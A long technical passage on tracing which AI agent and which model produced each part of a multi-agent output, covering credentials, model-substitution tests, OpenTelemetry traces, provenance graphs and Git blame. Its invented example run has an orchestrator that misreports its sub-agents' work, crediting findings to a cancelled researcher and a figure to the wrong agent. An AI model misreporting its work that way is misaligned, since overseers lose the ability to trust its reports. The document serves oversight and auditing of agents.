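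These credentials may not identify which agent produced an output, because they belong to workloads, which are running programs. If one program runs the orchestrator and all its sub-agents, a single credential could cover them all, and the database could not distinguish the coder from a researcher. Separating them requires a credential for each agent instance and a log that links each credential to a run.

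The other gap is that the agent's credential identifies the program and not the model. The draft treats the language model as a separate service that the agent calls, and it sensibly forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, since someone could manipulate the model into revealing them. The first researcher could therefore have presented the same valid credential before and after the switch to the fallback.

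In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card with its name, skills and address so that agents from other organisations can find it. The publisher can sign the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. The reader still has to trust the publisher about the agent's skills and any model the card mentions.

Standards bodies are still at an early stage of work on agent identity. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It outlines a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. The paper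 drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for November 10.

The workload identity working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a document of its own. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate proposal to the group from February, would give agents independent identities.

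### Testing a model by its outputs

A credential does not identify the model, so a customer who doubts the provider has to look for evidence in the outputs. Bruckner's test asks for one-word answers to trivial questions, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models do not choose randomly, and each has its own biases. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The test asks ten such questions in four languages, many times each, and measures how far the distribution of answers is from that of a trusted copy of the model.

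Across 165 models, the full set of questions had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of impostors. A cheaper version with 240 queries had an error rate of 9.5 percent and cost a few cents at most. When few services substitute models, a failed test is weak evidence of substitution. If 50 of 1,000 services had substituted a model, the cheaper version would correctly flag about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 90 others, so only about a third of the flagged services would have made a substitution.

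Differences between providers also make it harder to identify a model from its answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed as much as those of some pairs of different models. Updated weights or a compressed version of the model could explain this without any dishonesty. The test excludes models that always reason before answering, because it needs a direct answer.

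In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models without documenting where requests go. They found 17 such resellers in use across 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers with LLMmap, a tool that compares answers to chosen questions with stored fingerprints of known models. Of the 24 models tested, 11 failed this identity check. At two resellers, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

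Zhang and colleagues checked how reliable such results are by setting up six services whose real models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At that false alarm rate, we would expect about one of 24 honest services to fail, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures. A second method, which tests whether two services' outputs come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.67 percent of honest cases and missed 18.67 percent of substitutions.

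Passing the test did not guarantee normal performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. If so, a record could name the right model and still be misleading about what produced the answer.

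### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also answer most requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The tester must run the advertised model locally, so the test works only for models with open weights.

The test takes each response and calculates how surprising each token was to the advertised model. It subtracts the surprise one would expect on average, adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread:

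z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

A response from the advertised model should usually score near zero. One from a different model may contain words that the advertised model would rarely choose, which raises the score.

Honest providers use different settings for randomness and repetition, which shift the scores of all responses together. The test therefore finds the temperature (the setting for randomness) that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and compares that count with what honest providers' settings produce. For one model under ordinary user settings, the test raised an alarm if more than 5 of 200 responses scored above 3.

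The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 ordinary honest services. The chance of catching a substitution depended heavily on which model the provider swapped in. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings, with a tenth of the 200 requests going to the substitute.

| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% |
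| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

When the substitute was the model's previous release, detection never rose above 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them answered by the substitute. This is a serious weakness, because a provider could very plausibly make that swap. Innocent causes can also set off the alarm, as happened in 79 to 99 percent of tests on one service that openly adds its own instructions to each request. Each test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

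For closed models, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. In simulations, it detected 95 percent of cases in which the reseller diverted as few as 15 percent of requests. Because it uses the official service as its reference, it can't show whether that service runs the model it advertises.

A provider could defeat any of these tests by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model. Everyday questions like Bruckner's make this harder but not impossible. A more basic limit on establishing authorship is that the tests assess a service from many responses, and Mei and colleagues note that partial substitution cannot be detected in any single one. The tests could show that the fallback's provider was probably honest that week, but not which model answered the first researcher's call.

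### Proof from the provider

Getting evidence of which model produced a single response requires the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe one way to provide it with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove what software it is running. The provider loads the model there and commits to its weights and settings. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed statement that links a signing key to that exact setup, and the key signs each output. If the provider changes the weights or settings, the attestation changes too, so a customer can detect even a small update that a statistical test would miss.

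The customer still has to trust that the provider set up the system correctly, and the method does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation process. The main obstacle is cost. Ristea and Mavroudis say commercial use would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that does not yet exist for AI services.

Verifiable inference replaces some of this trust in hardware with a check on the computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it used a model with a particular hash without revealing the model. Other schemes, including SVIP, TOPLOC and DiFR, also depend on the provider's cooperation. Mei and colleagues cite them as evidence that such checks can work even though the same model gives slightly different numerical results on different machines.

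Both approaches identify a model by a hash of its weights, not by its name. To conclude that the fallback model wrote the first researcher's findings, a customer would also need a reliable list matching hashes to models. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model from its published weights, but for a closed model the customer must rely on the provider or on an auditor with access to the weights.

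## Execution traces

An execution trace records one run as a set of spans. Each span records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, and links it to the step that started it. These links show how the calls fit together, which can be unclear from a log that gives only a name, a model and a time for each call.

When the hypothetical run begins, the harness creates a trace ID and puts it on every span. Each span also has its own ID and stores the ID of its parent, the span that started it. The orchestrator's span has no parent. It is the parent of the first researcher's span, which is the parent of the span for each of that researcher's model calls. Each span also records its start and end times, a status that can indicate an error, and attributes, which are named values such as the model requested. A program can rebuild the tree from the parent IDs, even if the spans arrive out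 of order or from several machines.

Instrumentation is the code that writes the spans. It usually wraps the functions that call models and tools, so the spans are instrumented records.

### Passing the trace to another program

Within one program, the instrumentation can keep the current span in memory. When a call leaves the program, the caller has to send the trace ID and its own span ID with the request. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, puts both in an HTTP header, with a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace. The receiving program keeps the trace ID, creates a new span ID and stores the caller's span ID as the parent. If the header is missing, the receiver starts a new trace with no link to the caller's.

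Some calls have no HTTP header. If the coder runs its script as a separate process, the harness can pass the same values in an environment variable. Two programs that exchange messages through a pipe can include the values in each message.

Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by a database company, describes how agents and tool servers produced separate traces of the same call when connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of giving agents access to tools. In version 1.39, OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP that place the server's span beneath the agent's if both sides pass on the trace context. If the agent framework already writes a span for the tool call, the MCP instrumentation adds its details to that span, because a second span would make one call look like two.

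### OpenTelemetry's names for agent steps

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give libraries a shared vocabulary, since two libraries can both write valid spans but use different names for the same thing. A "create_agent" span records the setup of an agent, usually on a remote service, and an "invoke_agent" span records one task given to it. A "chat" span covers a typical model call, and an "execute_tool" span covers a tool call. Version 1.41 added "invoke_workflow" for a process that coordinates several agents or model calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also distinguishes agents on a remote service from agents that run inside the caller's own program.

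These are the fields that matter most for authorship:

| Field | What it holds | Which spans | When to fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.agent.name | A readable name, such as "Math Tutor" | Agent | When available |
| gen_ai.agent.id | The agent's unique identifier | Agent | Where applicable |
| gen_ai.agent.version | The version of the agent | Agent | When available |
| gen_ai.request.model | The model requested | Agent and model call | When available |
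| gen_ai.response.model | The model that answered | Model call | Recommended |
| gen_ai.response.id | The identifier of one answer | Model call | Recommended |
| gen_ai.input.messages, gen_ai.output.messages | The text sent and received | Agent and model call | Only if someone turns it on |

OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call don't include the agent's name. To find which agent made the call, a program has to follow the parent links up to the nearest agent span. If a link is missing, the trace still records which model was called, but the program can't tell which agent called it. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, asks its customers to put the agent's name on every span. This repeats the name many times, but it identifies each span's agent even when a parent link is missing.

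The agent ID may not identify a single run. OpenTelemetry's example ID, which begins with "asst", looks like the ID of an agent stored on a remote service, which would stay the same across calls. The ID of the "invoke_agent" span identifies a run better, because each invocation has a new one.

Version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry semantic conventions removed the responding model from agent spans, according to release notes reproduced in GitHub's *feat(semconv): update dependency open-telemetry/semantic-conventions to v1.41.1* (2026). The removal seems right, since one agent run can include answers from several models and a single field could hold only one of them. But after an upgrade, a program that looked for the responding model on the agent span would find nothing and would have to read the model calls underneath.

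OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI will probably change again. Its working group for them started in April 2024, and they are still labeled "Development". In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them from the main standard to a separate repository, where a notice at the old address, *Moved*, directs readers. The new repository had no official release as of August 21, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), so the latest numbered release was still version 1.41.1, from before the move. Existing instrumentation that uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old field names until someone switches it over. Two agents in one run may therefore record the same thing in different fields, and a team that keeps traces for years should record which version each one follows.

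Greptime thinks the core concepts have settled and that building on the conventions is a reasonable bet. The basic tree of agents, model calls and tool calls looks safe to rely on, but the field names look less so.

### The example run as a span tree

In the tree below, the first researcher's definition specifies model-A, and model-B is the fallback. All the other agents use model-C. Times are in seconds from the start of the run.

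```
invoke_agent orchestrator                                0–171
├─ chat          requested C, answered C                 0–8
├─ invoke_agent researcher-1                             8–62
│  ├─ chat       requested A, error: unavailable         8–9
│  ├─ chat       requested B, answered B                 9–30
│  ├─ execute_tool web_search                            30–33
│  └─ chat       requested B, answered B                 33–62
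├─ invoke_agent researcher-2   cancelled by harness      8–41
│  └─ chat       requested C, no answer                  8–41
├─ invoke_agent coder                                    62–140
│  ├─ chat       requested C, answered C                 62–118
│  ├─ execute_tool run_script                            118–124
│  └─ chat       requested C, answered C                 124–140
└─ chat          requested C, answered C                 140–171
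```

The trace shows the fallback as two model calls under the first researcher. The request to model-A failed after one second, and model-B gave both answers that followed. Even if the orchestrator's summary omitted the switch, the trace would still show it.

When a gateway or a provider makes the fallback, the harness sends only one request, so the trace has a single model call with different names in the requested and responding fields. The names can also differ without a fallback, because the requested name may be an alias for the dated version that produced the response. A program that looks for fallbacks has to recognise aliases, or it will flag many ordinary calls.

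The trace shows that the second researcher's model call ran for 33 seconds, but it lists no responding model. The harness made the call and no answer came back, which contradicts the orchestrator's claim that three findings came from that researcher. Honeycomb advises that the caller write the "invoke_agent" span, which is useful here because if the second researcher had recorded its own invocation and been cancelled before it started, the trace might have had no entry for it.

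A search for spans with errors could easily miss this cancelled call, because OpenTelemetry's release notes for version 1.41 specify that instrumentation should not treat a client's deliberate cancellation of an HTTP request as an error. The model call's missing fields are a weaker clue, since the responding model is only a recommended field and might be missing from a successful call too. The safest solution is for the harness to add its own attribute, like the non-standard "cancelled by harness" field in the tree.

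### How agent systems record sub-agents

Anthropic's products differ in what they record. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company added trace export to its Claude platform as a public beta in October 2026. The export covers direct calls to the models and Claude Managed Agents, the hosted service in which a lead agent directs others. According to Honeycomb, these traces already follow the OpenTelemetry conventions.

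Claude Code's traces only partly follow the standard conventions. According to Honeycomb's documentation, Claude Code records the conversation ID, the requested model, the tool name and the tool call ID, but no agent names. Its span names also begin with "claude_code" instead of using the standard names. Honeycomb labels a span without an agent name "Unknown", so all the agents in a run would have the same label on its timeline. Honeycomb provides a configuration that adds names as spans pass through a collector, a program that receives and forwards trace data. Any such rule needs another value on the span that differs between sub-agents. Otherwise, it would give every span the same name, and all the work would appear to come from one agent.

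Sub-agents that inherit their parent's name cause the same error. Honeycomb warns against this and asks for a distinct name for each agent. The error would be particularly hard to spot because it would appear in an instrumented record, which people have good reason to trust more than an orchestrator's summary.

Frameworks also differ in what they count as an agent. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), some agents exist to coordinate others, and ADK records them with "invoke_agent" spans like the rest. CrewAI calls a group of agents a crew, and OpenTelemetry recommends recording a crew with an "invoke_workflow" span. A coordinator with three workers would appear as four agents in ADK, but as one workflow and three agents in CrewAI. Counting contributors by agent spans therefore gives different totals for the same arrangement, and the ADK total may include a coordinator that wrote nothing.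 The CrewAI count assumes that its traces follow OpenTelemetry's recommendation. Developers were still working on instrumentation for CrewAI and for LangGraph, another popular framework, when Greptime published its guide in May 2026.

### What the tree leaves out

The last model call in the tree produced the whole closing summary, including all twelve claims of credit. The trace correctly records the orchestrator as the author of that text, but it doesn't show which sentences rework the first researcher's findings and which the coder's. OpenTelemetry's conventions divide each message into parts, such as a block of text or a tool call, but have no field linking a sentence or a line to its source.

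Parent links show which step started another, but not whose output it used. In the tree, the coder and the first researcher are both children of the orchestrator. The coder started as soon as the researcher finished and may well have used its findings, but the tree would look the same if the coder had ignored them. Recording which outputs a step used requires a provenance graph, which links each artifact to the steps that produced it and those that used it.

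A trace can also miss files. The coder's script wrote the chart to disk during the "run_script" step. A tool call's span can hold the tool's name, arguments and result, so the chart appears in the trace only if one of those refers to it. If the script had also called a model through a plain web request, the trace would show nothing beneath "run_script" and so would not record that a model had contributed to the chart.

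A trace covers only the code that someone has instrumented. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers have to find places in each framework's code to attach the instrumentation, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with a program that checks the spans they produce and engineers who review the plan and the code. For now, a missing span may mean that nothing happened or that nobody instrumented that part of the system, so it is good evidence against a claimed contribution only where the instrumentation is known to cover every call of that type.

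A span can also be recorded without a link to its parent. If a proxy drops the trace header between the harness and a remote sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans form a separate trace. A shared conversation ID would show that the two traces belong together, but not which call started which. Matching them by time is unreliable. Both researchers started at second 8, so an unlinked model call at second 10 could belong to either. Clocks on different machines may also disagree by more than the gap between two calls.

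A crash can have a similar effect, because instrumentation normally sends a span only when the step ends. If the program running the first researcher had crashed at second 40, it might already have sent the spans for its finished model calls, each with the ID of a parent span that never arrived.

### Sampling

Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. In head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when it starts, and later spans usually follow that decision. A system that keeps a tenth of its traces therefore has a full record of one run in ten and none of the rest. This is fine for measuring average response times but poor for answering questions about authorship, which tend to be about one particular report.

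Head sampling also can't favour the runs that someone is likely to ask about. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that instrumentation should fill in at the start of a span so that a sampler can use them. For a model call, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The list can't include the responding model, because no model has answered yet. When the orchestrator's span began, the invented run looked the same as a run without a fallback or a cancellation.

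Tail sampling waits until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, so a team can keep every run that contains a cancelled call or an unexpected model. The collector has to hold all the spans until then, which is awkward for agents that work for hours. The worst arrangement is for each service to sample independently. If the harness and a remote sub-agent each keep a random tenth of their spans, both sides of a call will be kept only about one time in a hundred.

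A team that cares about authorship can avoid most of these problems by keeping every agent, model and tool span. These spans are small if the team leaves out the text of the prompts and answers.

### Prompts and outputs

By default, a trace records that a model answered but not what it wrote. OpenTelemetry makes the message fields opt-in and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. If the coder queries a customer database, the returned rows become part of its next prompt. A trace that captured that prompt would copy the rows into the monitoring system, where anyone with access to the traces could read them. Tool arguments and results raise the same concern.

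The other reason is storage. A model call's input field holds the chat history the model received, so each span in a long conversation repeats most of the one before it. Suppose a sub-agent makes 20 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to its conversation. The finished conversation is 40,000 tokens, but the spans together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens.

A trace that leaves out the text can settle only some questions of attribution. In the invented run, the tree alone shows that the second researcher produced no output, which is enough to reject the three findings credited to it. The orchestrator also credited the first researcher with a figure that the coder computed. The tree isn't enough to catch that error, because the first researcher ran a search and the coder ran a script, and either step could have produced a number. Catching it requires seeing the outputs, or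 at least being able to check them.

For sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. The text can then have stricter access rules than the trace. OpenTelemetry provides a Python package with a hook that uploads prompts and answers to outside storage. A team can also have its collector remove sensitive passages before the spans reach the monitoring system, though this may remove text that someone later needs.

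A harness can put a content hash of each output on the span instead of the text. Anyone with a copy of the first researcher's message can then hash it and compare the result with the trace. The conventions' fields for agent and model spans don't include a hash, so this requires a custom attribute. The harness should compute the hash from the full text before any filtering or shortening, because changing a single character produces a different hash. For the same reason, a hash can't connect the first researcher's message to the orchestrator's paraphrase of it.

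Hashing doesn't always hide the text. If the coder returned only "12.4 percent", someone with the hash could try every value from 0.0 to 100.0 percent and find the match within 1,001 attempts. A keyed hash, which mixes a key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Using a reference and a hash together is better than using either alone, because the reference locates the text and the hash shows whether the text has changed since the model returned it. Someone who can edit both the stored text and the span could still make the hash match altered text, so some systems also protect the log against editing.

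OpenTelemetry leaves retention periods, access rights and storage location to whoever operates the system, as Boyu Wang points out. The trace and the text will often be kept for different lengths of time, and a reference is useless once the text behind it is gone. So is a hash if nobody kept a copy of the text to compare it with. For example, if a team relied on Claude Code's own transcripts for the text, the default deletion after 30 days would leave it with only a tree of names, models and times. The team could still show that the fallback model did the first researcher's work, but not what that work was. A reasonable policy is to keep the tree for as long as anyone might ask who made the report, and to keep the text of the final report's direct inputs for just as long, even if the rest expires sooner.

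## Linking each artifact and each part of it to its maker

The span tree of the invented run does not show whether the coder used the first researcher's findings. A provenance graph lets someone trace the finished chart back to everything that went into it.

### The PROV model

Researchers who build these graphs for agents usually start from PROV, a general standard for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

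Because an entity has "fixed aspects", something that changes may count as more than one entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge. Likewise, a script may be a different entity after an edit.

Named relations connect the nodes:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | The "run_script" step used the script |
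| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The chart came from "run_script" |
| wasDerivedFrom | Someone transformed, updated or built on one entity to make another | The chart reworks the findings |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity | The chart is the coder's |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The coder ran "run_script" |
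| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent did work for another | The coder worked for the orchestrator |

Attribution in PROV is looser than authorship, since it means only that the agent had a role in some activity that produced the entity. Moreau and Missier attribute one document to two people, one who edited it and one who wrote it. A valid PROV graph could therefore attribute the chart to both the coder and the orchestrator, so a reader also needs their roles to identify the author.

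PROV can also link an agent's activity to a plan, meaning the steps the agent intended to follow. A harness could store a sub-agent's instructions as a plan, which would preserve the inline agent definitions that Anthropic's hosted service doesn't save. Because a plan is itself an entity, the graph could also show that the orchestrator wrote it.

### The chart as a graph

Suppose that the harness passed the first researcher's findings to the coder. The graph behind the chart then looks like this, with times in seconds and the responsible agent and model on the right:

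```
chart
└─ wasGeneratedBy  run_script, 118–124            coder
   └─ used  script
      └─ wasGeneratedBy  model call, 62–118       coder, model-C
         ├─ used  task message
         │  └─ wasGeneratedBy  model call, 0–8    orchestrator, model-C
         └─ used  findings
            └─ wasGeneratedBy  model call, 33–62  researcher-1, model-B
               └─ used  search results
                  └─ wasGeneratedBy  web_search, 30–33  researcher-1
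```

To save space, the drawing leaves out the user's request and the first researcher's own task message.

Suppose one bar in the chart shows a number for the wrong year, and someone wants to trace the error. "run_script" produced the chart from a script that the coder wrote with model-C. When it wrote the script, the coder had a task message from the orchestrator and the first researcher's findings. The first researcher wrote those findings with model-B, the fallback, from search results. The error could therefore have come from the coder, the orchestrator, the first researcher or a web page. If the graph is complete, the second researcher can be ruled out, because no path leads from it to the chart.

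The graph has narrowed the search to four artifacts behind the chart. Someone still has to open them and find the earliest one with the wrong year.

### Matching artifacts by content hash

A program can follow this path only if it can recognise the script that "run_script" used as the script that the coder wrote. A single harness can give each artifact an ID. That stops working when a file moves to another machine or a different system picks it up, but a content hash still identifies the file. Each step records the hashes of what it took in and what it put out, shortened here to four characters:

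```
model call, 62–118     in 7c1e (findings)    out a41f (script)
run_script, 118–124    in a41f (script)      out e09b (chart)
```

A program joins two steps wherever the output of one has the same hash as the input of another. Renaming the script does not break the link, because the hash depends only on the file's contents. If the coder saves a corrected version, that version gets a new hash and the old one keeps its record, which fits PROV's rule that a changed thing can be a new entity.

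Artifacts with identical contents have the same hash. If two research agents both return "No results found", the hash alone can't show which agent's message a later step used. The record therefore needs to identify the step that produced each artifact, as well as the artifact's hash.

More often, charts that look the same have different hashes. Some charting software writes the time of creation into the image file, so running the same script twice gives two hashes. Cropping the chart or converting it to another format also changes the hash. The new file can then be traced to the original only if the program that made the change recorded its input and output. Signing these records so that outsiders can rely on them is a separate step.

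### Writing the graph during the run

Some agent frameworks already save prompts and responses, but typically separately from records of the rest of the work. A scientist reading a prompt may then be unable to tell which simulation produced the numbers in it, or which later step relied on the answer. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to link prompts and responses with the rest of the work in one graph.

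PROV-AGENT treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent. The model is an entity with a name, a provider and settings such as temperature. The graph links each tool run to the model calls that informed it. It also includes ordinary steps, such as a physics simulation, and details of the machine they ran on.

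An open-source program called Flowcept captures the data. A developer adds one line of code, called a decorator, above each tool's function, and Flowcept saves the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. The developer also wraps the model in code that saves each prompt and response. Flowcept can't record a call that bypasses this wrapper. The sample code requests "gpt-4o", an alias, so the saved name would not identify the version that answered.

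The first version of the software records only an agent's ID and name, although the design allows for more, such as the version of its tools. The graph could show that "researcher-1" produced the findings but not which instructions it was following. Flowcept creates the agent's entry when an MCP tool server starts, so if several sub-agents shared one server, the graph would apparently attribute all their tool runs to a single agent.

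Souza and colleagues tried the system on a planned setup for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer. A physics model predicts the effect of different settings on the layers to come, and another program scores the options. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks one, and its choice becomes an input to the next decision, so one bad choice could affect every layer above it.

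The researchers had not finished the live connection between the sensors and the simulation, so they ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the real one. In one query, they started from a surprising decision about layer 2 and retrieved the prompt and response behind it. The trial shows that people can use a single graph to answer such questions across agents and ordinary programs. The researchers did not measure how many links the software missed or how much it slowed the work, and they tested only one kind of decision-making agent, not an orchestrator with sub-agents.

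Another query follows a decision forward to everything it might have affected. Because each decision uses the one before, a query that starts at layer 2 returns every later decision, and a print can have thousands of layers. The graph can't show which of those decisions would have changed if the one at layer 2 had been different.

A graph can use PROV's vocabulary and still not record authorship. Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* describes a coding agent that writes a PROV-style graph as it works. In their sample, "wasAssociatedWith" links each action to the run, whereas in PROV it links an activity to an agent. This does little harm with one agent, but with several the graph would not show which one acted. They also use PROV's "wasInformedBy" to link each action to the one just before it. In PROV, that relation means that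 one activity used something the other produced, so a program that followed PROV's definition would infer exchanges that may never have happened. Typical queries took 13 to 31 milliseconds, and Aryan and Ekaputra left testing the accuracy of the answers for later.

### Rebuilding the graph from a log

Many runs leave only a log of tool calls in time order. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that reconstructs a graph from such a log after the run and requires no change to the agents' software.

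AgentTrails first looks for exact matches. It collects identifying strings from each tool's response, such as filenames, web addresses and storage IDs. If a later call's arguments contain one of those strings, the system adds a link:

eⱼ → aᵢ if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(aᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here K(eⱼ) is the set of strings that identify the artifact from call j, and refs(aᵢ) is the set of references in the arguments of call i. The condition j < i excludes artifacts that did not yet exist at call i.

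The system then collects weaker clues, such as a number or a column name that appears in one response and again in a later call, and stores them as candidates. A language model reviews the draft graph and the candidates, then proposes changes. The software rejects any change that breaks the time order or refers to a node that doesn't exist. The finished graph keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes separate, so a reader can decide which to rely on.

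In the invented run, AgentTrails would link the script to the step that ran it if the command contained the filename. If two agents had written a file in turn, both versions would have the same filename, and the matching rule, as Wu and colleagues describe it, would link a later call to both. A graph written during the run could record which version the harness supplied.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem and a gene analysis. In the physics example, the graph shows that several separate calculations feed into one constant, which two later calculations use. The log lists the same calls one after another and doesn't show these connections. They also marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs but had not finished testing the system against them, so its error rate is unknown.

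Reconstructing the graph afterward is the only option for a run that nobody instrumented. It also lets a team compare runs from different frameworks, which is the main purpose of AgentTrails. For a new system where authorship matters, recording the graph during the run is better, because the harness already has the links that AgentTrails must infer. Even then, someone has to judge the content to establish some links.

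### Derivation, influence and support

In PROV, an artifact produced by a step is not necessarily derived from every artifact that step used. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. PROV does not specify how to decide whether a derivation took place.

Wang and colleagues give a stricter test: the new content must be a transformation of the old, such as a copy, a summary or a translation. Besides influence, meaning that a step would have gone differently without the input, they also distinguish support, where one piece of content gives good reason to accept another. PROV has no relation for support. These examples show how the three can come apart:

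| Case | Derived | Influenced | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coder's script prints 12.4 percent, and the orchestrator writes "about an eighth" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The script prints 12.4 percent, and the orchestrator writes "about a fifth" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The first researcher warns that one set of data is unreliable, and the coder charts another | No | Yes | No |
| A statistics page that no agent opened also gives 12.4 percent | No | No | Yes |

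Credit for a sentence depends mostly on derivation. In the second case, the coder still deserves credit for the calculation, although the orchestrator's sentence is wrong. Influence matters more for finding which agent caused a failure.

Derivation is transitive, so if the report reworks the researcher's note and the note reworks a web page, the report derives from the web page. But the web page may not support the report's claims, because each step can go slightly beyond its source until the last claim goes well beyond the first. Judging support also requires a standard for how strong the evidence must be. Wang and colleagues want annotators to set that standard in advance, because it can't be derived from the graph.

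### Files that several agents edit

Code that agents work on usually already has a history in Git, the most common version control system. Git saves changes in commits, and each commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who put it into this version of the history. They differ if, for example, the orchestrator applies a change that the coder wrote. The names come from settings on the machine that makes the commit, and Git doesn't check them, so an agent that uses Ana's settings will appear in the history as Ana.

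A commit has only one author field, so people credit additional contributors by adding lines that start with "Co-authored-by" to the end of the commit message. These lines are ordinary text, but sites such as GitHub recognise them. They apply to the whole commit, so if a commit lists the first researcher and the coder, a reader can't tell which of them wrote a given line of a file.

By default, the "git blame" command shows the last commit to change each line of a file. It compares the current file with the version before the latest commit and attributes any new or different lines to that commit. It then traces the remaining lines further back until every line has a commit.

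Git's blame command credits each line to whoever last changed it, so correcting one letter transfers the whole line to whoever made the correction. An agent that moves a function is credited with writing it unless the user turns on an option that looks for moved lines, and that option can miss short ones. Squashing several agents' commits into one removes the separate commits that blame relies on. The problem is worse for prose than for code because many people write each paragraph as a single long line, so an orchestrator that adds a comma is credited with the whole paragraph. Putting each sentence on its own line limits the error to the sentence that changed.

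The harness can attribute lines to sub-agents by committing after each sub-agent finishes and putting that agent's ID in the commit's author field. If two agents edit the same folder at the same time, a commit could include both agents' changes, so each agent needs its own working copy.

### How much of a file each agent wrote

Suppose that one agent writes a file of 100 lines. A second agent then rewrites 30 of them and changes only the spacing in another 20. The file still has 100 lines. The agents' shares depend on the rule:

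| Rule | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Last edit | 50 | 50 |
| Last edit, ignoring formatting | 70 | 30 |
| First origin | 100 | 0 |

The last-edit rule, Git's default, credits the second agent with every line it changed in any way. The AI-Q study applied the same rule to whole files. The first-origin rule credits whoever created each line, however much the line has changed since. This helps identify who introduced a function, but it gives the second agent no credit for its work on 30 lines. The rule that ignores formatting changes is the most sensible of the three for determining who wrote the current version of the file.

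Git can ignore changes in spacing, which is enough to get the 70 and 30 here, but not if the second agent's formatter breaks each of the 20 lines in two. The file then has 120 lines, and Git credits the second agent with all 40 pieces plus its 30 rewrites, or 58 percent of the file. A perfect rule would credit the 40 pieces to the first agent, giving it 90 lines and the second agent 30. The second agent's share would still fall from 30 to 25 percent, although nobody had changed its lines, so percentages of lines are a rough measure at best.

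Git can also skip a chosen commit when it assigns lines, which works well for a commit that contains only formatting. If the second agent had put its rewriting and formatting into one commit, skipping that commit could attribute many of the 30 rewritten lines to the first agent. A harness should therefore have agents commit formatting separately.

None of these rules measures how much an agent changed within a line. The 30 rewrites would count the same whether the second agent had replaced an algorithm or renamed one variable throughout.

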